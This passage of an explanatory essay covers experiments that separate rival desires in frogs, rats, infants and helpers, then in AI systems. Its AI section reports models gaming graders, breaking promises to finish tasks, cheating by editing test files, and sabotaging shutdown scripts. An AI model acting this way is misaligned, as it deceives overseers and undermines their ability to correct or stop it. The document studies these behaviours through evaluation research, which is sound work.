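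Dennett also has a version with frogs. Conservationists move the last frogs of a species to a zoo with no flies, where keepers flick pellets of food past them. After some generations, all the frogs descend from frogs that lived on pellets. At some point it becomes right to say they want pellets, but we shouldn't expect to find the exact day. Our pond frog may be in a similar position. For some purposes it is useful to say that it wants flies, and for others that it wants food or small dark moving things. If Dennett is right, a biologist who knows how the frog behaves, how its eyes work and why its ancestors survived is not missing a further fact about which of these it wants.

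Indeterminate desires are easier to accept in frogs than in people. If no fact decided whether Mary wanted soup or a saucer of mud, something would have gone badly wrong. Lewis thought it as obvious as anything in philosophy that our words have fairly definite meanings, and looked for constraints strong enough to explain this. Dennett answers that such extreme cases hardly ever arise in practice. He compares interpreting a person, whose life provides a great many clues, to solving a crossword. Constructing even a small puzzle with two complete solutions takes a lot of ingenuity, and it gets much harder as the grid gets bigger.

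The disagreement between Lewis and Dennett is therefore narrower than it looks. Elliott points out that Lewis also expected everyday psychology to give no definite answer in rare or strange cases, so the two could agree that Mary wants soup and that the frog wants nothing so specific. They would still disagree about the perverse interpretations in Lewis's proof. The crossword analogy doesn't rule these out, because they are constructed to fit a person's behaviour perfectly.

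### When history or internal structure could decide

A theory might distinguish the desires of two frogs that have all the same dispositions to act. Whether anybody could discover the difference depends on the theory.

| What fixes the object | Could history decide? | Could internal structure decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness and naturalness | Yes, since what is reasonable depends on the life the subject has led | Yes, if it shows which of its species' usual states the subject is in |
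| What ends the search and reinforces it | Only as a record of what has done so before | Partly, by showing what switches the state off |
| Biological function | Yes | Only by identifying the mechanism that evolved |
| Reward learning | Yes for the individual's past learning, as evidence of what drives it | Yes |
| Pleasure | No | Only if we can recognise pleasure in the brain |
| An inner representation | Yes, if its meaning depends on its past | Yes, by finding the representation and its role |
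| Nothing further | No, once the rival interpretations fit equally well | No |

Elliott shows that Lewis rejected the idea of assigning desires to a person purely on the basis of her evidence and behaviour, although many philosophers read him as doing this. Lewis wrote that a man, Karl, might want fame even though the best interpretation of Karl considered alone would not include that desire. Karl might be in a brain state that plays the role of a desire for fame in people generally but has unusual effects in him. Somebody who compared his brain with other people's could therefore discover a desire that his behaviour did not reveal.

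Theories based on biological function give history the largest role. On such a theory, the pond frog and a frog from Dennett's zoo could be physically identical and still have desires with different objects, as a breeding record would show. This approach is less useful for deciding whether Maya wants to be on time or to sit near the passenger, since natural selection had no chance to work on either desire. A theory based on reward or inner representation would help more. If a scan showed that her brain treated punctuality as a reward on mornings when the passenger was away, that would be evidence about what she wanted, even if she never had to choose between the two. Quine would accept the scan as information about how Maya's brain produces her behaviour. But if both interpretations fitted everything she was disposed to do, he would deny that the scan showed which was true.

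## Experiments that separate desires in animals and people

Although nobody can tell a frog that the pellet in front of it is made of lead, a psychologist can make a rat dislike one kind of food, return the rat to the lever that used to deliver that food, and see whether it still presses. Experiments like this recreate in a laboratory what happened to Maya when the passenger changed his bus.

An old dispute about rats in mazes shows the basic design. A rat starts from the south arm of a plus-shaped maze and learns that there is food at the end of the east arm. It may have learned to go to that place or to turn right, and either would take it to the east arm as long as it starts from the south. So the experimenter starts it from the north, where a right turn would take it west.

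To interpret the result, the experimenter has to be sure that nothing else relevant changed, for instance that the west arm doesn't smell of food. The rat also has to be able to tell where it is. In a bare room with nothing to mark the east, it could only repeat its turn, even if it was trying to reach the place.

A rat that goes to the right place may not be going there for the food. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of the maze experiments, describes how experimenters can check this with a second test in which they spoil the food.

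### Spoiling the food

Many psychologists once thought that food simply strengthens whatever an animal did just before getting it. On that view, the sight of a lever, rather than a desire for food, makes a hungry rat press it, and the rat need not expect anything. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives two criteria for a goal-directed action: the action has to reflect knowledge of its result, and the animal has to want that result at the time.

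Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other half an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, after it has eaten the food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food arrived.

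In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Illness might make a rat press less by leaving it weak or wary of food in general, but this would apply equally to the other group, which had an aversion to the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups therefore differed only in which food had become unpleasant, which could affect their pressing only if the rats connected the lever with a particular food.

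The experimenters leave the rat's beliefs about the lever alone and take away one of the things it might have been pressing for. In the table of Maya's beliefs, we instead kept a desire fixed and varied what she believed.

### Why no food arrives

Without any food during the test, the rat has to rely on what it remembers about the lever and the food. If the lever had kept delivering food, a rat with an aversion to it would have pressed, tasted something disgusting and pressed less afterwards, even if it had no idea what the lever was for, because an unpleasant consequence can weaken a response.

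A later experiment on brain damage confirms that the two kinds of test measure different things. Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning*, damaged a part of rats' brains that deals with taste. The rats still learned to press a lever and pull a chain for food. But eating their fill of one food affected their choice of action less than it should have, though only in the test without food. They seem to have had trouble remembering what the food was now worth to them, and getting the food during the test made up for this.

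### Two actions and two foods

In that experiment, one action earned food pellets and the other a starchy solution. Designs with two actions and two foods have become standard because they allow each rat to be compared with itself. A tired or unwell rat should do less of both actions, so if a rat does less of only one, the reason must involve what that action earns.

*A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a recent version. Each rat has an hour to eat up to 15 grams of one food, either grain pellets or sugar pellets. It then spends ten minutes with both actions available and neither rewarded. Afterwards, the experimenters let it eat freely from both foods for ten minutes to check that it has lost its appetite for the food it ate earlier. They later repeat the procedure with the other food.

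Feeding an animal until it has had enough also helps with the earlier question about the frog. On Russell's definition, an animal that stops when it is full wants a full stomach, whatever fills it. If that were all a rat wanted, an hour of eating grain would reduce its work for grain and for sugar alike. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a 2026 study, mice learned to press for one flavour of a liquid food and then, before the test, spent 45 minutes drinking either that flavour or another. They drank the same amount either way. After limited training, they pressed less if they had just drunk the flavour they had learned to press for, so at least part of what they wanted was that flavour.

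Experimenters have identified what an animal wants more precisely by pairing one flavour in a mixed drink with illness, after which thirsty rats cut back on whichever action had earned that flavour. But devaluing a food this way can't easily separate a desire for the food from a desire for the pleasure of eating it. A food that causes nausea stops being enjoyable, so a rat that wanted the food for its own sake and one that wanted it only for the pleasure would both press less.

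### Whether the rat has found out

Maya's bus test only works if she hears that the passenger has switched. Similarly, a test on rats may only work if they have discovered that their own tastes have changed. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then became ill. When the rats were later tested without sugar water, only those that had tasted it again since their illness pressed less. Balleine and colleagues favour the explanation that one bout of illness makes the sugar water taste unpleasant in future, but the rat has to taste it to discover this. In the same way, people who have been ill after eating oysters sometimes order them again, and learn only at the first mouthful that they now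 find them unpleasant.

The same thing happens with thirst. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes rats that learned, while hungry, to earn pellets with one action and sugar water with another. When later made thirsty, the rats worked harder for the sugar water only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. A tester who hadn't given them that experience might have wrongly concluded that thirst doesn't affect what a rat wants.

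The psychologist Robert Rescorla paired one of two foods with illness just once, and his rats immediately did less of the action that earned that food, without needing to taste it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference from their own results had to do with how close the action was to the food. In their boxes, rats had to push open a panel after pressing the lever, whereas Rescorla's rats could go straight to the food.

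To test the idea, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sugar water as the reward, they gave eight of the rats an injection that made them ill immediately. The other eight got the injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, without any sugar water, both groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats that had been ill immediately performed the second less often. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it again made them perform the first action less often but did not affect the second.

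It is therefore unclear how much the rats that hadn't tasted the sugar water again still wanted it. Their first action suggests that they wanted it as much as ever, but their second suggests that they wanted it less. Balleine and colleagues think that a conditioned reaction to the surroundings directly influences the action near the food, whereas the earlier action depends on how good the rat has found the food to be. Eight rats per group is a small sample, but the result agrees with several earlier experiments. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify a desire with a single disposition, because measuring only one of the two actions would not have revealed the conflict.

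### What habit does to the result

After enough practice, many rats keep pressing a lever for a food they would refuse if offered it. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger the action and the animal doesn't take into account what the action will bring. So if a rat presses less in a devaluation test, it was probably pressing for the food, but if it keeps pressing, it may still want the food or may be acting from habit.

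The amount of practice only partly explains when a rat forms a habit. Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat forms a habit when it no longer notices that working faster brings more food. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments that point to a different explanation. Rats that can press a lever for long, uninterrupted periods may form a habit after earning about 360 pellets. But in one experiment, rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone still pressed less for a spoiled food after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pellets.

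Bouton and his colleagues noticed that about half of those tones had passed without any food. When they arranged for every tone to bring at least one pellet, the rats formed a habit, even though they made the same number of rewarded presses as rats that earned food in only half the tones. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable. This can't be the full explanation, because when the signal was instead the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was predictable. Still, it gives testers a reason to check whether a behaviour is just a habit. Maya's six years of identical mornings are the sort of training that produces habits, so if she boarded the 8.10 the day after the passenger changed his bus, she might have done so without thinking.

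### Mistaking a desire for a habit

Habits have been hard to produce in people in the laboratory. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but people with three days kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training, two of them with Tricomi's task.

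One of the five shows how an experimenter can check what people believe. In it, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and counted how often the students still pressed the pedal for that side. A student who pressed might have formed a habit or suspected that the shock was still coming. Afterwards, the experimenters asked each student how confident she had been that the signal no longer meant a shock.

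Two more teams failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, but found that most of their participants kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack after only one day. Both teams concluded that the task produced habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, proposed a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it right away, and may have planned to take it home. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, to avoid looking greedy. Others may have pressed because they were bored.

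They tested this by replacing the snacks with money. Pressing for one of two outcomes now lost money, while pressing for the other still earned it. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three, and the extra training again made no difference to how much they cut back on pressing for the losing outcome. A statistical procedure still sorted the students into two groups, but most of the 36 in the less responsive group had also cut back, though by less. This group also rated the losing outcome as more pleasant than the other students did, apparently because some had misunderstood the instructions. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two earlier teams, they found that how much people cut back was similarly connected to how much their liking for the snack had fallen.

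The correlation in their own experiment was modest (0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1), so failed devaluation probably doesn't account for everybody who carried on. Some studies also report producing habits in people, including *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, which introduces a new task for doing so. But the point about method seems right. A group can like a snack less on average while some of its members still want it, and a tester needs to know that a particular person has stopped wanting it before calling that person's behaviour a habit.

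### Toys that change places

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiments are a good example of how to construct a separating case, although they don't test anybody's actual desires. An infant watches a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, say a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The person might be reaching for the bear or towards the left. Once the infant loses interest and looks away sooner, the experimenter swaps the toys behind a curtain. The person then reaches either left, where the ball now is, or right, where the bear is.

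Infants tend to look longer at what they didn't expect. According to the summary in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023), babies of six and nine months looked longer when the person reached to the same place for a different toy. They seem to have taken the bear to be the goal. They didn't react this way when a rod touched the toys instead of a hand, which suggests they weren't just linking whatever moved with whatever it touched.

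The looking times are evidence about what the infants think the person wants. The person is following the experimenter's instructions and may have no interest in the bear. But the swap would work equally well on a child who was choosing for herself. If the child reaches for the bear in its new place, she wasn't just reaching to the left before.

Woo tested the same two possibilities with three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things themselves. At that age, infants who had seen an ordinary series of reaches did not expect the next one to follow the toy. But if they first saw someone reach for the same toy wherever it was, they expected her to keep reaching for that toy, and if they saw her reach to the same place whatever was there, they expected her to keep reaching to that place. So very young infants treat reaching as aimed at something without assuming what, and they use varied examples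 to decide, much as a tester would.

Some pairs of desires still lead to the same choice after the swap. A person who reaches for the bear may want the bear, or she may want to avoid the ball. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that researchers usually assume infants will see such a choice as approaching one toy and not as avoiding the other. To separate the two, an experimenter can replace the ball with something new. Someone who wanted the bear should still reach for it, while someone who was only avoiding the ball no longer has a reason to. When Feiman and colleagues showed infants consistent examples of approach and of avoidance, seven-month-olds recognised only the approach.

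A person who reaches for a teddy bear may want that particular bear or any bear. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, tested whether 12-month-olds make this distinction when they watch someone reach, in six experiments with trucks and dolls. The infants expected the person to reach for the same general kind of object as before. They didn't use finer differences between one truck and another, or keep track of which individual object the person had reached for. These results show how infants interpret other people, but they would be a poor guide to what infants want themselves, since a child who has lost a teddy bear may not accept a replacement.

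### Helping someone or escaping the sight of them

C. Daniel Batson has spent much of his career trying to separate two desires that often lead people to help. Someone who sees a stranger suffering may want the suffering to stop for the stranger's sake, or may want to stop feeling upset by it. Helping usually satisfies both desires. Batson's "empathy-altruism hypothesis" is that empathic concern, a feeling such as sympathy or compassion for someone in need, gives people a final desire for that person's welfare. He set it out again in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009). Egoists disagree, because they think every final desire is for some benefit to oneself.

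Batson's test for separating these desires is whether people still help when they can easily leave. If Maya's sister is crying in the next room and Maya only wants to stop being upset by the noise, she could go for a walk, which would do nothing for her sister. In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that people who only want to end their own discomfort should help less often when leaving is easy, whereas people who want the other person to feel better should help about as often either way.

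In the first experiment, published in 1981, 44 female students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, "Elaine", receiving electric shocks. Elaine was clearly suffering, and explained that she had once been thrown against an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place. Some observers had agreed to watch only the first two of ten rounds of shocks, so they could leave if they refused. The others would have to watch the rest. To vary how much empathy they felt, Batson and his colleagues had told half the observers that Elaine's interests and values were very like their own, and the other half that they were very different.

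In a second experiment, with 48 observers, the experimenters used a supposed side effect of a pill to lead some people to think they felt mainly sympathy for Elaine and others to think they felt mainly distress. In a third, published in 1982, 84 students heard about Carol, who had broken both legs and needed help to catch up with a course. Escape was hard if Carol was about to join the listener's class and easy if she would be studying at home. The experimenters varied empathy by asking students either to imagine how Carol felt or to stay objective and attend to the information about her situation.

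| Percentage who offered to help | Low empathy, easy escape | Low empathy, hard escape | High empathy, easy escape | High empathy, hard escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaine, first experiment | 18 | 64 | 91 | 82 |
| Elaine, second experiment | 33 | 75 | 83 | 58 |
| Carol | 33 | 76 | 71 | 81 |

People who felt little empathy were far less likely to help if they could easily leave, while those who felt more were about as likely to help, or even more likely. The groups were small (the 18 per cent in the first row is two women out of 11), but the same pattern appears in all three experiments, and In-Mind counts more than half a dozen experiments that use this reasoning.

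A reader commenting on the blog post *Not for the sake of selfishness alone* pointed out a possible flaw in the Elaine experiments. People with an easy escape may have thought they had three options (to leave, keep watching or swap places), while the others had only two. Leaving might then have seemed especially selfish, and some people may have swapped places out of guilt. But guilt would not explain why an easy escape made the low-empathy observers so much less willing to help, unless it affects only people who feel empathy, as some egoists suggest.

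### Other selfish reasons to help

A person with an easy exit can avoid watching someone suffer, but she may still have other selfish reasons to help. She may want to avoid guilt, feel pleased with herself, or keep from remembering Elaine's face all evening. Batson and his colleagues devised separate tests for several of these motives. In *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), the psychologists Batson and Shaw use the results to argue that people help from a mixture of selfish and unselfish motives.

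To test whether people helped to avoid guilt, the experimenters gave them a good excuse not to help, such as letting them know that most others had refused. This made people with little empathy less willing to help, but had little effect on those with more. To test whether people wanted the satisfaction of having helped, the experimenters sometimes arranged for the other person's problem to go away before anyone could help. Someone who wanted that satisfaction should have been disappointed, but people with high empathy were as pleased as when they had solved the problem themselves.

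People might also help Elaine so that they won't be upset by remembering her later. This is harder to rule out, because leaving the room doesn't make them forget her. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues told participants that a training technique would either strengthen their memory of a needy student's story or erase it. Those who felt empathy offered to help even when they expected to forget her. This result counts against the explanation only if participants believed that a psychologist could erase a memory, which some of them may well have doubted.

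In 1987, Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. They gave participants a harmless pill and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so helping could not improve it. People who felt empathy and believed this were less willing to help, as Cialdini's explanation predicts. Two years later, Batson's group replied with a different test. They told some people that they were about to have an experience that would put them in a good mood anyway. This should have removed the need to help if people helped only to cheer themselves up, but those who felt empathy helped just as much. The two methods should have agreed, and it isn't obvious which is the better test. Talk of a drug that stops moods from changing may distract people from the person in need, and the promise of a pleasant experience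 may not make up for sadness now.

Ten years after the pill experiment, Cialdini and new colleagues proposed another explanation. People who empathise with someone tend to see part of themselves in that person, so in helping they may be helping themselves. The researchers asked people how far they would go to help a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. A measure of this "oneness" predicted people's willingness to help, and once the researchers controlled for it, empathy did not improve the prediction. Batson's group answered that empathy also increased help for a stranger from a rival university, and that ratings of oneness didn't explain the effect.

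Even if Cialdini is right about the correlation, it probably doesn't make helping selfish. The amnesiac in the library could want Rudolf Lingens to escape without wanting to escape, because he didn't know that he was Lingens. But someone who feels at one with her brother still knows, when she offers to take an electric shock in his place, that it will hurt her and not him.

Another explanation, besides egoism and Batson's hypothesis, is that people may help Elaine because they think it is the right thing to do. They would then still help even if they could easily leave. To separate concern for a person from a sense of duty, Batson and colleagues let participants move a seriously ill girl up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children who needed it more. About a third of those told to listen objectively to an interview with the girl moved her up, compared with almost three quarters of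 those asked to imagine how she felt. Fairness was a reason not to move her, so participants who did so seem to have wanted something for that child in particular.

### How strong the case for altruism is

Many experiments on empathy, including Batson's, compare people told to imagine another person's feelings with people told to remain objective. A 2020 meta-analysis by William McAuliffe and colleagues found that instructions to remain objective reduce empathy, but instructions to imagine someone's feelings do not significantly increase it compared with no instructions. This suggests that in studies like the one about Carol, the high-empathy group reacted roughly as people ordinarily do, while the "low empathy" group felt less empathy than usual. The finding doesn't undermine the comparison between easy and hard escape.

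The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson judged in *Unto Others* (1998) that the experiments count against some simple forms of egoism but don't refute egoism in general, because an egoist can always propose another, more private benefit. They argued from evolution instead. Suppose natural selection favours parents who look after their children. One parent wants her child to do well for its own sake. Another wants only to feel good, and looks after her child because she believes she will feel good if it does well. The second parent will stop if she loses that belief, or if her child's troubles don't affect how she feels. Sober and Wilson argued that the first parent's motivation is more reliable and so more likely to have evolved.

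Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder reviewed the debate in 2010 and were unconvinced by this argument. They pointed out that evolution might have made the second parent's belief very hard to lose, in which case she would be just as reliable. They thought more highly of Batson's experiments, which they believed had made real progress on a centuries-old philosophical question without settling it. They were particularly concerned about false beliefs, since an observer who could leave Elaine might have wrongly expected to go on feeling upset after leaving, and an egoist with that belief would help her.

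Testing selfish motives one at a time also leaves a gap. A person might help Elaine out of guilt when they have no excuse for not helping, and for the pleasure of seeing her relieved when they do have one. They would then pass each test for a different selfish reason. An experimenter could make this explanation harder to defend by removing several benefits at once, for example by giving people an excuse, an easy exit and no news of what happens to Elaine afterwards. An egoist would then need to name a benefit that remained, and experimenters could design a test for that one too.

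## Testing what an AI system wants

Batson had to compare different people, some with an easy escape and some without, because he could not put the same observer through his experiment twice. A tester can make two copies of an AI system, give them different beliefs and see whether they act differently. She can also repeat one situation a thousand times and record what happens inside the system while it acts.

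In this section, saying that an AI system "wants" something means only that the goal of getting it explains the system's behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have desires in a fuller sense, but we can interpret the tests without taking a side. For example, someone who thinks a chess program wants nothing can still ask whether it is playing for a win or a draw.

### A coin that moved

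In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described training an agent to play a simple video game, CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system gradually learns to do more of whatever has earned it a reward. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed somewhere else, the agent still went right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a famous example of a system that produces the right output for the wrong reason.

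The logic is the same as in the plus-shaped maze, where starting the rat from the north distinguished going to a particular place from making a particular turn. The result rules out the possibility that the agent wanted the coin wherever it lay, provided the agent could recognise the coin in its new position. If it had learned to recognise coins only next to the end wall, it might have been looking for the coin and missed it.

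The result doesn't show what the agent wanted. It may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or the wall that stands there, or it may just have learned to move right. A level that ended on the left would help to distinguish the last possibility from the other two.

Developers can prevent this mistake by moving the coin around during training, so that going right no longer reliably earns the reward. This works because they can put the coin and the end of the level in different places. The reward itself is the one rival goal they can't separate from the reward in this way.

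### Pleasing the grader

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader scores its answers. The grader is usually an automated process, such as a program that runs the model's code and checks the result. A model that writes good code may want to do what the user asked, or it may want whatever the grader will score highly. If the grader rewards what users want, both desires lead to the same code. More varied training tasks don't help much in telling the two desires apart, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well on all of them.

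Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to separate the two goals by changing what a model believes (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The simplest way to change those beliefs would be to tell the model, in its instructions, that the grader likes one thing and users another. But a model may not believe this, or may realise it is being tested. In one trial, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. A model devoted to users would have done the same, so the test failed to tell the two apart.

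The researchers instead trained models further on thousands of invented news articles, textbooks, meeting transcripts and other documents that treated the new belief as fact. They wrote roughly 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described what somebody preferred or rewarded, but the researchers avoided showing an AI system acting on that information, so that a model could not just copy behaviour it had read about.

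Changing one belief at a time was not enough to identify what a model wanted. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts to use them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may be trying to please users and have inferred that they like comprehensions too. The researchers saw such an inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it used them.

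So they taught each copy of a model two opposed beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The measure is then:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

The gap will be positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. A model that just likes comprehensions will write them equally often in both copies, so its gap will be zero. The researchers also used the choice between single and double quotation marks, and between two ways of handling errors. Besides users, they set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which they expected to matter least.

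The invented documents do the same job as the news that Maya's passenger has changed his bus.

### What the models did

To check the method, the researchers first trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its new goal least well. That may explain the result, and training had at least moved this version towards users. But the method is mainly meant to distinguish users from graders, so a wrong result on that distinction, in a case where the answer was known, is a concern.

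The researchers then tested four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's model o3, taken before any safety training. They made 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of parties and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whichever party it was paired with. The differences in how much the snapshots sided with each of the other parties changed much less.

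That contrast suggests that the snapshots hadn't merely become more responsive to authorities in general. But it could also arise if the model had always slightly favoured the grader, and later snapshots showed this more clearly because they remembered the documents better. The researchers separately checked whether later snapshots learned the documents better, and whether they reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them. They concluded that neither adequately explained the rise. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

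Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete its work. Beforehand, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. Each percentage is based on about 300 trials.

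| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| A model that followed only the grader | Always | Never |
| A model that followed only the leadership | Never | Always |
| Early snapshot of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's behaviour is close to the first row. On ordinary honesty tests, with a grader that rewards honesty, it might have looked like a model that kept its promises. The early snapshot broke its promise less often in both conditions than the model had before reading any documents. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made both snapshots more honest, but this wouldn't explain the difference between them. They found a similar pattern in a second task, in which the model would suffer for refusing to falsify official reports.

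Another organisation, Redwood Research, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files meant to test their code. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the one that cheated. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

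### What the grader test leaves open

A model may want a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues don't try to separate these desires, but their method suggests a way to do it. A tester could teach one copy of the model that its training is over and that scores no longer affect what happens to it. If the copy wanted high scores only to avoid modification, it should then stop caring about the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that people who look only for AI systems that care about reward may miss similar motivations that are at least as plausible.

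A model might also want to do what OpenAI wants, but treat the grader as better evidence of this than anything the leadership says, just as an employee may judge what a company values by what it pays bonuses for. The model would be mistaken about what the leadership wants, but its goal would still be to do it. One published example counts against this reading. The late snapshot recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and broke its promise. But the researchers chose that example because it was striking, so we can't infer from it how often the model reasoned this way.

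The remaining limits are mostly about the documents. Training a model on 20 million tokens of invented text (a token is a word or part of one) might change it in unintended ways. The documents about one party might be more convincing than those about another, although this wouldn't explain a change between snapshots trained on the same documents. A model may also recall a belief when asked but fail to use it in a long task, so a gap of zero could mean either that the model ignores the grader or that it didn't absorb the belief well enough to use it. The evidence that training increases reward-seeking comes from a single training run.

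### Whether models resist shutdown to survive

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that several of the thirteen models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, over more than 100,000 trials in total. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when nobody had told them to allow it.

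These models may have resisted shutdown because they wanted to survive, or only because it would have stopped them from finishing the maths.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate these explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They put Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar situation 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted it as complying only if its next action was to ask for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

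| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions, and the way to comply is to ask for the next problem | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| The request to shut down comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

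The last row separates the two desires most clearly. Once the maths is done, a model that cared about the maths has no reason left to resist, whereas a model that wanted to survive has as much reason as before. The instructions in the two rows above it also remove the first model's reason to resist, by stating that complying matters more than the maths. Google DeepMind found that o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time with the clarified instructions and when the shutdown came after the task, in 500 trials each.

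Some of the original "resistance" was hardly resistance. In the first condition, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. The team also noticed that it sometimes did nothing because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown, so they added the explanation of how to comply. But in the second condition it occasionally tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run, which is harder to explain as confusion about how to comply.

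The results count against a strong desire to survive, but not against a weak one. A model that wanted to survive but cared more about following explicit instructions would also have complied every time. To look for a weaker desire, we could give a model two equally good ways of doing a task, one of which ends in its shutdown, without telling it which to choose. Over many trials, even a slight preference for avoiding shutdown should show in its choices.

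The test also works only if the model believes the threat, because a model that thinks nobody will really wipe it has no reason to resist, whatever it wants. In 33% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply in the first condition, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the second condition the figure was 89%, though of far fewer failures.

Clearer instructions worked better on some models than on others. When Schlatter and colleagues told models to allow the shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 almost always complied, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction outranked all others reduced the figure to 2%. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4. Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance, and cautions against drawing broad conclusions from a single task with nothing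 serious at stake.

In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, one reader objected that resisting shutdown in order to finish a task is the behaviour to worry about. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so many different final goals could lead it to want to keep running as a means. One of the researchers agreed that the models might have reasoned this way about the maths, but saw no evidence of a tendency to preserve themselves that would carry over to other situations. The two could therefore agree about what the models wanted in this experiment and still disagree about how worrying it was.

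### Looking inside the system

When a model takes a wrong step, independent evidence about its beliefs would help show whether it has another goal or only made a mistake.

Researchers can get some of this evidence by training a small separate program, called a probe, to read a model's activations, the patterns of activity inside it as it runs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could still identify from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

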